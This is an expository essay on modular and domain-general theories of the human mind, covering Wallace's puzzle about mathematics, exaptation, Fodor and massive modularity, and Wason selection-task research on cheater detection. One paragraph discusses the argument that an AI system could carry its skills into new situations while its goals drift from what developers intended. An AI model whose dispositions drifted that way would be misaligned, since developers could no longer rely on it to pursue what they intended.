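# Modular and Domain-General Accounts of Human Intelligence, and What They Imply About How Trained Systems Generalize

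## Why humans can do mathematics that evolution never selected for

Cognitive scientists disagree about how people reason. Modular accounts hold that the mind consists largely of specialized mechanisms, each of which handles one kind of problem, such as recognizing faces or judging quantities. Domain-general accounts hold that people also have a capacity for reasoning about problems of any kind, which they use whenever they have to think hard. Both accounts have to explain how people do mathematics, science and engineering with brains that evolved among hunter-gatherers, who had no use for calculus.

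The problem is nearly as old as the theory of natural selection. Alfred Russel Wallace, who arrived at that theory independently of Charles Darwin, raised it in 1869 at the end of a review of the geologist Charles Lyell's work, and set out the full argument in *The Limits of Natural Selection as Applied to Man* (1870). He began from a principle he shared with Darwin, that selection improves an animal only as far as the improvement helps it survive against its rivals. Selection therefore cannot produce an organ that is useless to its owner, or one far more developed than its use requires. If humans had such an organ, Wallace argued, something other than selection must have helped produce it.

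Alfred Russel Wallace thought the human brain was larger than natural selection could explain. From skull measurements, he put the average brain of the great apes at 10 on a common scale, that of the peoples he called "savages" at 26 and that of "civilized man" at 32. He thought mathematical ability varied far more than brain size. The best mathematics students at Cambridge often scored more than thirty times the marks of those at the bottom of the honours list. He thought the gap between a good mathematician and a member of a tribe that counted only to three or five was probably greater than a thousand to one, yet the ratio of their brain sizes might be no more than 6 to 5. He concluded that selection could have given foragers only "a brain a little superior to that of an ape", whereas they had "one very little inferior to that of a philosopher".

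Wallace could not see what use early humans had for the abstract notions of form and number behind geometry and arithmetic. He thought natural selection could more easily explain justice and benevolence, since a tribe whose members practised them would do better against its neighbours. To explain the other abilities, he proposed that "a superior intelligence has guided the development of man", much as breeders had produced the dray-horse and the Guernsey cow. He allowed that this explanation might be wrong, but held that the difficulties would remain and would point to some law more fundamental than natural selection.

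Much of his evidence is worthless. He ranked "lower" and "higher" races by skull volume, in some cases from a handful of specimens, and claimed that foraging peoples had no words for abstract ideas and no foresight beyond their simplest needs. In *The Cognitive Niche*, the psychologist Steven Pinker (2010) answers him partly by rejecting this picture. Pinker argues that foraging itself rewarded cause-and-effect reasoning, which people later extended to abstract subjects. But the demands of foraging explain a large brain more easily than they explain algebra. Pinker grants that foragers had no occasion to practise science or mathematics, and that doing so would not have helped them survive and reproduce.

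Darwin had feared something of the kind. On 27 March 1869, before he had seen the review, he wrote to Wallace, "I hope you have not murdered too completely your own & my child." After reading it, he replied on 14 April that he differed "grievously" and could see no need for any additional cause in the case of man. On 26 January 1870 he complained that Wallace wrote "like a metamorphosed (in retrograde direction) naturalist". The complaint was partly fair, because Wallace had argued in 1864 that intelligence and social instincts would have benefited a community from their first appearance, and so would have come under selection. Darwin reread that paper in 1870 and challenged Wallace to overturn his own doctrine. When Wallace received *The Descent of Man*, Darwin's fuller account of human evolution, in 1871, he found it "not as yet altogether convincing" on his own "special heresy". Darwin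 answered that two men who had reached their conclusions independently could hardly agree in full.

Natural selection works through differences in how many offspring individuals left in past environments. Our distant ancestors never solved differential equations or steered rockets, so none of them left more offspring by being good at either. A present-day aptitude for calculus may then be a by-product of traits that spread for other reasons, a later adaptation that arose once mathematical ability began to increase reproductive success, or a skill that people build during their own lives through teaching and practice. Later adaptation is the least promising explanation, at least for calculus, which is about a dozen generations old and which most people in those generations never studied. The by-product and learning explanations can easily both be true, since a brain whose capacity to learn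 calculus is a by-product of other traits still has to learn it.

### By-products, exaptations and adaptations

Wallace thought a useful organ could arise only through selection for its use or through foresight. The palaeontologists Stephen Jay Gould and Elisabeth Vrba (1982) used the term *exaptation* for a third possibility, in which a feature is useful for something selection did not build it for. They reserved *adaptation* for a feature that natural selection built for the role it now plays. Lysozyme, an enzyme in mucus and most other bodily secretions, is probably an adaptation for killing bacteria, whose cell walls it dissolves.

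A *by-product* is a feature that originated as a side effect of something else, not because of any use of its own. Darwin described one in the *Origin of Species* in 1859, in a passage that Gould and Vrba quote. The bones of a young mammal's skull have not yet fused, and the seams between them help the head through the birth canal. Darwin attributed the seams to "the laws of growth" because young birds and reptiles, which only have to break out of an egg, have them too. Mammals then came to use the seams in birth. So a decade before Wallace's essay, Darwin had described a feature that existed before its use and needed no guiding intelligence to prepare it.

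An *exaptation* is a trait that arose for one use, or for none, and now serves another. Feathers are the usual example. In a scenario that Gould and Vrba borrowed as an illustration, without endorsing it, feathers first kept the ancestors of birds warm. Larger feathers on the arms then helped these animals catch insects and, only later, fly. In a further use, Africa's black heron spreads its wings like an umbrella over shallow water and looks for fish in the shade.

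These definitions overlap, which matters when people apply them to the mind. The seams in a mammal's skull, for example, originated as a by-product and are now an exaptation. In *Exaptation Revisited*, Lloyd and Gould (2017) point out that a trait cannot be an exaptation for the function it was selected for, but feathers could be both an adaptation for warmth and an exaptation for early flight. They also complain that evolutionary psychologists have stretched the term into incoherence. Strictly, an exaptation must improve survival or reproduction now, and it is far from clear that skill at algebra does. In the looser sense common in writing about the mind, any existing trait put to a new use qualifies.

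Some biologists reject the term "exaptation." *Why exaptation is an unnecessary term in the science of form* (2015), a post on the blog Why Evolution Is True, gives penguins as a counterexample. The earliest fossil penguins already swam and could not fly, but their wings were less modified for swimming than those of later species. On this view, a wing that changes function and then improves at the new one is an ordinary adaptation. The dispute is about vocabulary, since both sides accept that old parts acquire new uses. The penguin, like the earlier bird example, illustrates that selection usually reshapes a part after its function changes. Algebra is too recent for that to have happened, so if it relies on older mental mechanisms, they still have more or less the form that their earlier functions gave them.

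Uncommonplace Book (2012), a blog, reproduces a passage that compares the brain to a computer that a factory installs to keep its accounts. The computer can also do many other, harder things because of how engineers build computers. The analogy can explain Wallace's surplus without foresight, but only if the brain is a general-purpose machine, as a computer is. A cash register also keeps accounts, but it can do little else. The analogy cannot settle whether the brain is more like a computer or a large collection of cash registers, because it assumes the brain is like a computer.

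### What a person transfers when she learns algebra

A girl whose great-grandparents lived by foraging can learn algebra at school. The mechanisms that might explain this differ mainly in how specialized they are. A *domain* is a class of problems or subject matter, such as faces, number or social exchange. A *domain-specific* mechanism works on only one domain. Her starting point was domain-specific if algebra grows out of an inherited sense of quantity that let her ancestors tell which of two berry patches was richer. A *domain-general* mechanism works on problems from many unrelated domains. An example would be the ability to hold several steps in mind while working out the next one, which would have helped her ancestors track an animal just as it helps her solve an equation.

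Much of her knowledge is not biologically inherited in either form. Her great-grandparents had no notation for unknowns and no rule for moving a term across an equals sign. She learned these from her teachers, who got them through a long line of other people. So perhaps only a readiness to be taught was transferred.

*Transfer* is the use of an ability in a task other than the one on which a person acquired it. It is *near* if the two tasks are alike, as when a girl who has practised on 3x + 5 = 20 can then solve 7y − 4 = 31. It is *far* if they are not alike, as when her practice with equations makes her better at chess or at weighing the evidence in a trial. Psychologists who test for transfer ask whether something a particular person learned helps that same person elsewhere. When people say that foraging abilities "transferred" to algebra, they mean that a trait which spread among our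 ancestors for one reason now supports another activity. This doesn't require any individual to have carried a skill from one to the other. Evolved traits could therefore support algebra in every child even if algebra lessons didn't improve anyone's chess.

A *capability* is what a person or system can do when it tries, and a *disposition* is what it tends to pursue, prefer or avoid. A student may be able to solve equations but never open a mathematics book again after the exam. Natural selection shaped both her capabilities and her dispositions, and both now operate in conditions her ancestors never met.

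Wallace thought that human dispositions, like human abilities, went beyond what their origins could explain. He told of Santal prisoners in India, captured in an insurrection and let out on parole to work for wages. When cholera drove them from the site, every man came back and handed over his earnings, two hundred of them walking thirty miles to do so. Wallace asked how feelings that grew from useful acts could attach themselves to "acts of which the utility was partial, imaginary, or altogether absent". This colonial anecdote is weak evidence, since a reputation for keeping one's word is useful in most places. But people who remember only his question about mathematics miss that he asked the same question about dispositions.

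Some writers on artificial intelligence cite human evolution as evidence that abilities spread further beyond training than dispositions do. They treat natural selection as a training process that rewarded leaving descendants. Human abilities now extend to rocketry, but human wants have not kept to the old target, as the use of contraception shows. A language model, a neural network trained to predict text and usually then to follow instructions and solve problems, is also used under conditions that differ from its training. The writers infer that an AI system might carry its skills into new situations but lose its *alignment*, the match between its dispositions and what its developers intend. How far the human case supports them depends on where human abilities came from. The comparison with a trained network looks closer if people owe rocketry mostly to a general reasoning capacity in each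 person than if they owe it to centuries of accumulated teaching.

### Three questions about generality

Arguments about whether human intelligence is "general" often mix up three questions that have separate answers. The first is how wide a range of unfamiliar problems one person can reason well about. The second is what the species can do collectively. People together have produced number theory, vaccines and spacecraft, but no one person could build a spacecraft alone, starting from ore. The third is whether the brain divides into parts that each serve one domain or relies on parts that serve many.

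Answering one of these questions does not settle the others. A brain made entirely of specialized parts might still support reasoning about almost anything, provided the parts can exchange results. A population of narrow specialists could cover every science if its members can talk and keep records. A chess master might have an excellent general mechanism and still have a skill that is no help outside chess, because most of that skill is knowledge of chess positions. Different evidence also bears on different questions. A brain scan that finds a region active only for faces is evidence about how the brain divides its labour, while the existence of calculus is mainly evidence about what humans have done together.

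Wallace's examples of civilized reasoning were law, government and science, which are the work of whole societies. Without remarking on the shift, he credited the power behind them to the ordinary individual and looked for it in the volume of that individual's brain. He found a figure of 26 where the achievements seemed to call for a far smaller one, and concluded that selection could not be responsible. But if a large part of the difference in people's mathematics lies in what they had the chance to learn, we would expect similar brains to produce very different mathematics.

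## The case for a mind made of specialized modules, and its critics

The modern debate about mental modules began with *The Modularity of Mind* (1983), in which the philosopher Jerry Fodor argued that people use specialized mechanisms to perceive the world but not to reason about it. Evolutionary psychologists, who explain mental mechanisms by the problems that ancestral hunter-gatherers had to solve, soon extended the idea to reasoning, which Fodor thought was a mistake. If people reason only with specialized mechanisms, their performance in new subjects such as algebra and rocketry should be much more uneven than if they also have a general ability to reason.

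### Fodor's modules

Fodor drew his examples from perception and language. He thought the mechanisms behind them tend to share nine features, which Egeland (2024) lists in *Making sense of the modularity debate*. These features are easiest to follow in a single case, such as a woman overhearing a sentence in her own language.

- The mechanism is domain-specific. It works on speech, not on music or traffic noise.
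- It is automatic. She cannot decide to hear the sentence as mere sound.
- It is fast.
- She has little conscious access to its workings. She knows what she heard, but not how she separated the words.
- It is *encapsulated*, which means that it cannot draw on everything she knows.
- Its outputs are shallow. It gives her the sentence, and she uses other knowledge to work out whether the speaker was joking.
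- It has a fixed place in the brain's wiring.
- It breaks down in characteristic ways. Some brain injuries leave people unable to understand speech although they still recognize other sounds.
- It develops at a characteristic pace and in a characteristic order, as children's speech does.

Fodor did not treat this list as a definition, since a mechanism could have some of the features without the others and so be more or less modular. But he called encapsulation the essence of modularity. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two lines of equal length look unequal because the arrowheads on their ends point in different directions. Someone who measures the lines learns that they are equal but still sees them as unequal, so her visual system evidently does not use what she has learned. Fodor thought encapsulation helped animals survive, because an animal that saw what it expected or wanted to see, instead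 of what was there, would soon die.

Fodor held that reasoning, problem-solving and the forming of beliefs depend on "central systems" that, unlike modules, can use anything a person knows. The cognitive scientist Dan Sperber gives an example in *In Defense of Massive Modularity*. A man who wakes and sees that the street is wet will conclude that it has rained, unless he remembers that the city washes the street on the first of every month and that today is the first. Almost any fact he knows could matter in this way. Fodor also admitted that cognitive scientists understood practically nothing about how central systems work.

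### Extending modules to reasoning

Leda Cosmides and John Tooby, two founders of evolutionary psychology, rejected Fodor's division. They compared the mind to a confederation of hundreds or thousands of small computers, each solving one problem that affected our ancestors' survival or reproduction. Their examples included recognizing faces, learning grammar, keeping track of one's position while travelling and noticing when someone cheats in an exchange. Sperber went further, proposing that the mind is modular "through and through", with some modules as small as a single concept. He recalls that even Tooby gently warned him against going too far. These views are known as *massive modularity*.

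The word "module" had changed its meaning. In *Evolutionary Psychology and the Massive Modularity Hypothesis*, Samuels (1998) reconstructs what evolutionary psychologists meant by it, which he calls a Darwinian module. This is an innate, domain-specific computational mechanism that natural selection produced and that all normally developing people share. It need not be encapsulated.

Samuels also found that these writers wavered between two ideas of a module. Sometimes they meant a separate device, like a pocket calculator, and sometimes something more like a program. An ordinary computer can run many programs, so a mind could contain thousands of specialized ones and still be a general-purpose machine underneath. Comparing the brain to a collection of cash registers requires the stronger claim that modules are separate devices.

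Fodor's main objection was that no set of modules could reason as people do. Each module performs a limited operation on limited information, so none could relate the date to why a street is wet. Sperber replied that many modules might be ready to act at once and compete for limited mental resources. On the first of the month, when the street is washed, the washing would be more prominent in a man's mind. The module that uses this fact would get the resources, and he would not infer that it had rained. His reasoning would respond to context without any single mechanism searching everything he knew. Sperber presents this as a possibility that Fodor had overlooked, not as a working model. It works only if the right facts become prominent at the right time, which is a large part of what Fodor wanted explained.

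### Three arguments from evolution

Cosmides and Tooby did not rest their case only on experiments. They argued that natural selection could hardly have produced a mind without many specialized mechanisms. Samuels lays out one of their arguments, about conflicting problems, in steps:

1. When two problems call for different solutions, one solution for both will usually be worse than two specialized ones.
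2. Specialized mechanisms will therefore usually outperform general ones, and selection will favour them.
3. Our ancestors had to solve a great many different problems, such as finding food, choosing mates and avoiding predators.
4. So we should expect the human mind to contain many specialized mechanisms.

Part of the case for specialized modules is that what counts as a mistake differs from one domain to another. For example, it is often right to help kin but wrong to have sex with them. Cosmides and Tooby imagine a general learner who discovers that sex leads to children and concludes that he should have sex at every opportunity. His descendants would be harmed by incest, and selection would soon eliminate this kind of learner.

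The argument is weakest where it infers that we have a design because that design would be better. Selection can only choose among variants that actually arise, and nobody knows which kinds of mind did. The first premise also has exceptions. Wheeler and Atkinson, in *Domains, Brains and Evolution*, consider a crab with some enemies that use pincers and others that crush. A device for cutting pincers might work better than a hard shell against the first kind of enemy, but it would be little use against the second. An animal that faces several related threats at once can do better with a decent defence against all of them than with an excellent defence against one.

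Another argument is that some behaviour depends on facts nobody could learn in a lifetime. The biologist W. D. Hamilton showed that selection favours helping a relative when C < rB, where C is the cost to the helper and B the benefit to the relative, both measured in reproductive success, and r is how closely the two are related. The benefit must therefore be more than twice the cost for full siblings, whose r is 1/2, and more than eight times the cost for first cousins, whose r is 1/8. Cosmides and Tooby argue that people whose behaviour strayed far from this rule would have left fewer descendants. But a woman cannot tell from her cousin's face how much to help him, or from what happens afterwards whether she helped too much, because the pattern emerges only over many generations. A mind that began with no inherited information, and learned only from what it perceived, could not discover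 the rule.

This is a good argument against a blank slate, but it concerns a disposition, how much to care for relatives, and has much less force for capabilities. People can learn by observation whether a snare holds a hare, but not how much a cousin's welfare should matter to them. They could have inherited their family feeling from selection and still use a general ability to work out how to build snares.

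Cosmides and Tooby's remaining argument is about the number of options. A task with 20 steps and 10 options at each has 10^20 possible sequences, and a mind that checked a billion per second would need about 3,200 years to check them all. Real problems can be at least as complicated, and a hungry forager has only hours to solve one. Cosmides and Tooby conclude that a mechanism with no built-in knowledge of its subject would be paralysed, because it would have to evaluate every alternative it could define.

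That last inference is doubtful. If a forager can tell after each step whether he chose correctly, he needs at most 10 tries at each of 20 steps, or 200 in all. If he cannot tell, but knows enough to rule out all but two options at each step, about a million sequences remain, and the same imaginary mind could check them in a thousandth of a second. He might have inherited that knowledge, but he might also have learned it on easier tasks or from a relative.

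The problem is harder for a person who knows a great deal, because she must find the few facts that matter now, and searching through everything she knows would bring back the combinatorial explosion. Wheeler and Atkinson looked to robots for evidence on whether a general mechanism could manage this. Shakey, an early robot that moved blocks between rooms, combined a general-purpose planning program with specific knowledge of its small world. It worked, but it was very slow and its surroundings hardly changed. Later robots, which Rodney Brooks and his colleagues at MIT built from layers of specialized behaviours such as avoiding obstacles, could move around busy offices and collect soft-drink cans. Wheeler and Atkinson tentatively concluded that general mechanisms might have solved our ancestors' problems, but would have lost out to faster specialized ones.

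A few simple robots can't settle how minds evolved. Wheeler and Atkinson also report that evolutionary psychologists regularly offered neural networks as examples of the general mechanisms they found implausible. Much larger networks now write software and discuss almost any subject. They were trained on far more text than a person could read in a lifetime, so they are a poor model of a forager. But they make it hard to argue that a general learner must always fail because there are too many possibilities.

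### The Library Model

Samuels thought that all three arguments, even if they succeeded, would fail to establish massive modularity. They might show that people inherit something specific to each domain, but it could be knowledge rather than specialized mechanisms. On his *Library Model*, a person reasons about everything with the same general mechanisms, which draw on inherited bodies of information about objects, living things, other people and so on. Like a book on poisonous plants, the information does nothing until it is used. Samuels limits this proposal to reasoning and allows that perception and language may be modular.

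The model deals with each argument in the same way. A general reasoner could inherit the information that incest is to be avoided and that cousins matter less than siblings, along with facts that narrow a search. Samuels agrees with Cosmides and Tooby that a general mechanism that treats every problem alike would do badly. But Cosmides and Tooby had not shown that specialized mechanisms beat a general one with a good library of inherited information. Some of their statements even allow for this kind of general mechanism, since they wrote that the mind's mechanisms have specialized procedures, specialized representations "or both".

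Experiments could in principle decide between the two pictures, but Samuels shows how hard this is with one of the best-studied proposals, a module for understanding other people's minds. In a standard test, Sally puts a marble in one place and leaves, Anne moves it, and the person taking the test says where Sally will look. Most four-year-olds answer correctly. Adolescents and adults with autism often found the test difficult, even with IQs in the normal range. People with Williams syndrome, a genetic condition that impairs many abilities, routinely passed although their average IQ was in the 50s or 60s.

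This looks like a module that is damaged in one group and intact in the other, but the results would be the same if the first group lacked a body of knowledge that the second had. People with Williams syndrome also failed more demanding tests of the same ability. Their module may be partly damaged, or the harder tests may depend on general reasoning, which is weak in these people. Samuels found no reason in the data to prefer one explanation.

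He had not shown that the Library Model is true, only that the case for modules had not ruled it out. The choice between the two accounts matters a great deal for learning new subjects. On the Library Model, a general-purpose mechanism can use knowledge that no ancestor had, so calculus would be one more body of knowledge to acquire and use. A mind with only specialized mechanisms would need one, or a combination of them, that can handle calculus.

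### How finely to divide the world into domains

Whether a mechanism counts as specialized depends on where one domain stops and the next starts. Wheeler and Atkinson define a domain as a problem that affected our ancestors' reproduction, or a set of suitably related problems. They treat generality as a matter of degree, with a desktop computer being more general than a pocket calculator, which is more general than an abacus.

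It is unclear which problems count as "suitably related". The crab's shell is a fairly general defence if each way of breaking it is a separate problem, but a specialized one if "being attacked by predators" is a single problem. Wheeler and Atkinson found no reason to prefer either description, and suspected that many disputes about the mind have the same flaw.

Whether an ability counts as specialized or general can depend on how we define a domain. Pinker thinks foraging rewarded the ability to work out causes and effects. The same ability is specialized if "how things work" is one domain, and general if snares, poisons and weather are three. It is more useful to ask which problems a mechanism can handle, and how well, than to argue about its label.

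### Unpredictable environments and general learning

Selection can tailor a mechanism only to a recurring problem, so it cannot have prepared a response to a novel one. The psychologists Dan Chiappe and Kevin MacDonald (2005) thought this left a gap in massive modularity, in a passage quoted in *Modularity in Cognition* (Barrett and Kurzban, 2006). If our ancestors' surroundings kept changing in ways that no inherited response could prepare them for, those who could also learn and reason about unfamiliar things would have had an advantage.

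Associative learning in animals supports part of this. A dog can learn that a bell predicts food, and a honeybee can learn that a colour predicts nectar. The bell and the food need not be connected in nature, and the dog's ancestors never heard a bell. Egeland cites Bolhuis and Macphail (2001), who argued that learning and memory mechanisms are not modular, and Reader, Hager and colleagues (2011), who argued that the evidence on primate intelligence does not fit a massively modular mind.

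However, animals do not learn all associations equally well. Rats readily learn to avoid a flavour that came before an illness, but they are much worse at learning to avoid a light or a noise that came before one. This difference could come from one general learning process with inherited biases, which is close to the Library Model, or from several specialized processes that work in similar ways. Even a general ability to learn what predicts what would be far from enough for algebra. Associative learning is therefore better evidence that natural selection can produce broad mechanisms than that human reasoning is one of them.

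### Modules as functional specialization

Barrett and Kurzban replied to many such criticisms by arguing that most critics had attacked Fodor's modules, which evolutionary psychologists did not believe in. They defined a module as any mechanism that natural selection has specialized for a function. Such a mechanism can be slow, respond to conscious effort, and combine information from many sources. They compared it to an internet search engine, which does a specialized job with access to the whole internet.

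A module still has limits, because it processes only information in a form it can use. Barrett and Kurzban define its domain by that form, not by subject matter. For example, a mechanism might conclude "q" from "if p then q" and "p" on any subject. Fodor regarded such a mechanism as too general to be a module. Sperber saw it as a perfect module, a kind of reflex that draws its conclusion whatever else the person knows. Barrett and Kurzban call it domain-specific because it accepts only if–then statements.

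That answer protects massive modularity but makes it a weaker claim. A mechanism that draws conclusions about taxes, mammoths and prime numbers is domain-general in the ordinary sense, whatever form its inputs must take. If it counts as a module, then a massively modular mind could include general reasoning. Barrett and Kurzban partly accept this when they write that it is not useful to ask whether a system "is or is not" modular. They prefer to ask what inputs each system takes and what it does with them.

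### Are the two sides talking past each other?

Pietraszewski and Wertz (2021) argue in *Why Evolutionary Psychology Should Abandon Modularity* that the whole debate rests on a confusion between levels of description. Vanilla ice cream can be described by its taste or by the structure of the vanillin molecule, and a drawing of the molecule is not wrong because it leaves out the taste. They distinguish three such levels for the mind. At the *intentional* level, a person holds beliefs, pays attention and makes decisions. At the *functional* level, there are only mechanisms that turn inputs into outputs. At the *implementational* level, there are cells and chemistry.

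Pietraszewski and Wertz argue that Fodor wrote at the intentional level. His central systems are "you", and his modules are the parts of the mind that "you" cannot reach, which is why you go on seeing the lines as unequal even when you know they are equal. Evolutionary psychologists write at the functional level, where the person who reasons is herself a collection of mechanisms, so there is no separate "you" for a module to be closed off from. Critics therefore took massive modularity to mean that people are bundles of reflexes with nobody in charge, when its defenders meant only that the mind consists of evolved mechanisms, their by-products and some random noise. Pietraszewski and Wertz consider this narrower claim a direct consequence of natural selection.

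They also think the confusion led critics to demand the wrong evidence. Different processes can share a component, just as a carpenter uses the same saw to make a chair and a canoe but follows different steps for each. Yet some critics took it as a refutation if two supposed modules shared a component.

Egeland grants that some people were talking past each other, but denies that this explains the dispute. Many writers on both sides, including several whom Pietraszewski and Wertz cite, used "modular" to mean that a mechanism works on a narrow range of information. That is a claim at the functional level, and it could be false. It also does not follow from natural selection. Egeland observes that one can derive Hamilton's rule from a standard equation for how selection changes traits, plus a few assumptions, but that nobody can derive a mind full of domain-specific mechanisms that way. He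 accuses Pietraszewski and Wertz of switching between the claim that the mind consists of evolved mechanisms, which hardly any biologist would dispute, and the contested claim that domain-general mechanisms could not do what the mind does.

Egeland is right about the part of the debate that matters most for human achievement, though Pietraszewski and Wertz explain much of the dispute. One of their examples is an exchange in which Chiappe and his colleague Gardner insisted that "we" sometimes have to think a new problem through, as though "we" were something beyond our mechanisms. But the objection doesn't depend on the word "we". If mechanisms respond well to certain inputs because those inputs recurred in the past, it remains unclear which of them would respond well to a new one.

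### What a modular mind could do with a new problem

One of Barrett and Kurzban's two answers relies on Sperber's distinction between a module's *proper domain*, the inputs it evolved to process, and its *actual domain*, everything that sets it off. Face recognition evolved for faces but also responds to things that look enough like them. Barrett and Kurzban suggest that driving may use mechanisms for avoiding collisions, that chess may use mechanisms for outwitting rivals, and that reading may use mechanisms for recognizing objects.

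Their other answer is that existing parts can be combined in new ways. The human immune system can fight germs that no ancestor ever met because it builds an enormous variety of receptors out of a limited set of parts. Speakers produce new sentences from old words in much the same way. Driving probably also combines kinds of perception and movement that had not been used together before.

Massive modularity therefore predicts uneven competence in new domains. People should do well when a problem resembles an old one enough to trigger the right mechanism, or when several mechanisms can share the work. They should do badly when no mechanism fits, and worst when the problem triggers one that gives the wrong answer. Rewording a problem without changing its logic should sometimes make it much easier or harder. The Library Model predicts some of this too, because the wording could affect which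 body of knowledge a person consults. Unless a modular theory specifies which mechanisms can combine, and how, it can explain almost any success after the fact.

Many students refuse to believe that 0.999…, with nines that never end, equals 1. They picture the number moving towards 1 without ever arriving. A modular account can explain this by saying that the students are applying a mechanism for tracking moving objects to infinite decimals. It is harder to say which old mechanisms the same students use when they follow the proof and change their minds.

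## Reasoning that depends on content: the Wason task and cheater detection

To test whether changing only a problem's subject makes it easier or harder, psychologists have mostly used a puzzle that the English psychologist Peter Wason invented in 1966. Results on it led Leda Cosmides to propose that people have an evolved mechanism for catching cheats, the best-known candidate for a reasoning module.

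### Four cards

Four cards lie on a table. Each has a letter on one side and a number on the other, and the visible sides show D, K, 3 and 7. The rule is that if there is a D on one side of a card, there is a 3 on the other. Which cards must one turn over to find out whether the rule is true of these four?

The answer is the D and the 7. A card breaks the rule only if it has a D on one side and a number other than 3 on the other. The D could have another number on its back, and the 7 could have a D. The K cannot break the rule, because the rule concerns only cards with a D. Many people want to turn over the 3 to see whether there is a D behind it, but the rule does not require every 3 to have a D, so no letter on the back of the 3 can break it.

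Most people miss the 7. *Tversky and Kahneman's Cognitive Illusions* reports that only five of the first 128 students who tried Wason's puzzle answered correctly. Almost half chose the equivalents of the D and the 3, and a third chose only the D. *The Wason Selection Task* (Ragni, Kola and Johnson-Laird, 2017) pooled 228 experiments and found that, when the rule was abstract, 19% of people who made one of the four most common choices were right. The share among all participants must have been lower.

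In 1982 the psychologists Richard Griggs and James Cox recast the puzzle as a check on drinkers' ages. Each card stands for a person, with a drink on one side and an age on the other. The cards show beer, cola, 22 and 16, and the rule is that anyone drinking beer must be over 19. Most people see at once that they should check the beer drinker and the 16-year-old, although the 16 has the same logical role as the 7 in the earlier version. *Reason and less* gives success rates of roughly 6% for arbitrary rules and 80% for rules like this one. In the experiments that Ragni and colleagues pooled, 64% were right on rules about what people may or must do, but only 29% on other everyday rules, such as one about how people travel to different places.

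### Familiarity and permission

Familiarity with a rule explains some results on the Wason task, but it doesn't seem to explain all of them. A rule about postage on letters helped only people who knew of such rules, and students may do well on the drinking rule because they know about drinking laws and can remember someone breaking one. If familiarity were the full explanation, people would do well on any familiar rule and badly on strange ones. But Cosmides, Barrett and Tooby (2010), in *Adaptive Specializations, Social Exchange, and the Evolution of Human Intelligence*, point out that people do badly on "if I eat cereal, then I drink orange juice" and well on "if you get a tattoo on your face, then I'll give you cassava root", an offer none of them has heard. Cosmides and her colleagues found no difference between familiar and unfamiliar exchanges. They also report the same pattern among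 the Shiwiar, who hunt and grow food in the Ecuadorian Amazon.

Patricia Cheng and Keith Holyoak (1985) proposed that people learn general rules about permission from everyday life. Ragni and his colleagues set these out in the supplement to a longer version of their analysis, *On selecting evidence to test hypotheses*:

1. Anyone who takes the action must meet the precondition.
2. Anyone who does not take the action need not meet the precondition.
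3. Anyone who meets the precondition may take the action.
4. Anyone who does not meet the precondition must not take the action.

Rule 1 leads people to check the beer drinker, and rule 4 leads them to check the 16-year-old. Putting a 3 on the back of a D doesn't require permission, so these rules don't help people with the abstract puzzle. Cheng and Holyoak called such a set of rules a *schema*. Their theory predicts that people will do well on any permission rule, whether it concerns beer, library books or filing forms.

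### A mechanism for catching cheats

Cosmides (1989) made a narrower proposal, that natural selection had given humans a mechanism specialized for exchange. She reasoned that people gain by exchanging favours and goods, but evolution can sustain exchange only if they recognize those who take without giving and stop dealing with them. Cosmides and Tooby (2015) say that this mechanism fits the structure of an exchange as a key fits a lock. The mechanism looks for *cheaters*, people who deliberately take a benefit without meeting the requirement attached to it.

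This theory predicts that people will sometimes give the wrong logical answer. If the cards for the cassava offer show "tattoo", "no tattoo", "cassava" and "no cawssava", only someone with a tattoo who got no cassava breaks the rule, so the logically correct cards are "tattoo" and "no cassava". But someone looking for people who took cassava they had not earned will turn over "cassava" and "no tattoo". Cosmides ran experiments with switched rules, in which the requirement comes before the benefit, and people chose the cards that would expose a cheater, so they had not simply become better at logic. The permission rules cannot easily explain the result either, because under a switched rule nobody owes cassava to a person without a tattoo, so the "no tattoo" card does not need checking.

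Gigerenzer and Hug (1992) kept the rule the same and changed whose side people took. One rule promised a weekday off to employees who worked at the weekend. People who took the employee's side tended to look for someone who had worked the weekend and got no day off, while those who took the employer's side tended to look for someone who had got the day off without working the weekend. In both cases, they were looking for cheating by the other side. This counts against any theory that people respond only to the rule's wording. It is weaker evidence for an evolved mechanism, since anyone who understands a bargain knows that either side can break it.

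The 2010 experiments tested more directly whether permission or cheating matters. Each participant saw one rule and had to find possible violations. In the first set, a tribe's law required people to tie a red volcanic rock round the ankle when they went out at night, stayed home or took out the garbage, depending on the version. The student participants liked going out, were neutral about staying home and disliked taking out the garbage. The next set used rules from a department store. The last three versions all used the rule that only students living in Dover City could attend its excellent high school, but varied the volunteers who had handled the paperwork.

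| What participants had to check | Correct |
|---|---|
| Wear the rock when going out at night | 20 of 25 (80%) |
| Wear the rock when staying home at night | 13 of 25 (52%) |
| Wear the rock when taking out the garbage | 11 of 25 (44%) |
| Get a signature for any sale over $30 | 18 of 25 (72%) |
| Get a signature on any blue inventory form | 12 of 25 (48%) |
| File any blue inventory form in the metal bin | 8 of 25 (32%) |
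| School rule, volunteers are mothers who may have cheated for their own children | 23 of 34 (68%) |
| School rule, angry volunteers want to embarrass their boss | 15 of 33 (45%) |
| School rule, absent-minded volunteers may have made mistakes | 9 of 33 (27%) |

Every rule in the table is a permission rule. Cheng and Holyoak's theory therefore predicts that people will do about equally well on all of them, but they did not. The rules about going out and staying home differ by two words.

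A further experiment, with about 350 people, used the school rule and separately varied whether the volunteers stood to gain, whether they meant to break the rule, and whether they could easily do so. In some versions, code numbers made cheating harder by hiding which child each file belonged to. When all three conditions held, 64% of participants answered correctly, compared with about 46% when any two held and about 26% when one or none did. People did worst where they had least reason to suspect a cheat, although the instructions always asked them to find violations.

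The evidence is messier than the claim that people detect cheaters with "pinpoint accuracy" suggests. The gap between the sales receipts and the signed inventory forms amounts to six people and is statistically significant only on a test that assumes the predicted direction. Participants also did better on staying home and taking out the garbage than the 5–30% that Cosmides and colleagues give for descriptive rules. This suggests that permission rules help a little even when nobody benefits from breaking them. Still, the scores followed the order that Cosmides had predicted.

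People also do well on rules about danger, such as wearing a gas mask near toxic gas, where there is nobody to cheat. When a story explained that garbage was hazardous and that the rock gave protection, 72% got the garbage rule right. Cosmides and her colleagues attribute this to another evolved mechanism, for spotting people who have not taken precautions. Such a mechanism should also detect accidental violations, since a worker who forgets a mask is in as much danger as one who refuses to wear it, and people do detect them easily. But adding a mechanism for each kind of rule people handle well makes the general theory harder to refute.

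### Do people reason about the cards at all?

Dan Sperber, Francesco Cara and Vittorio Girotto (1995) thought that people mostly choose the cards that seem relevant once they have understood the rule. "If there is a D, there is a 3" makes people think of Ds and 3s, so they turn those over. They will choose correctly if the case that would break the rule is easy to imagine and worth finding, as an underage drinker is and a D without a 3 is not.

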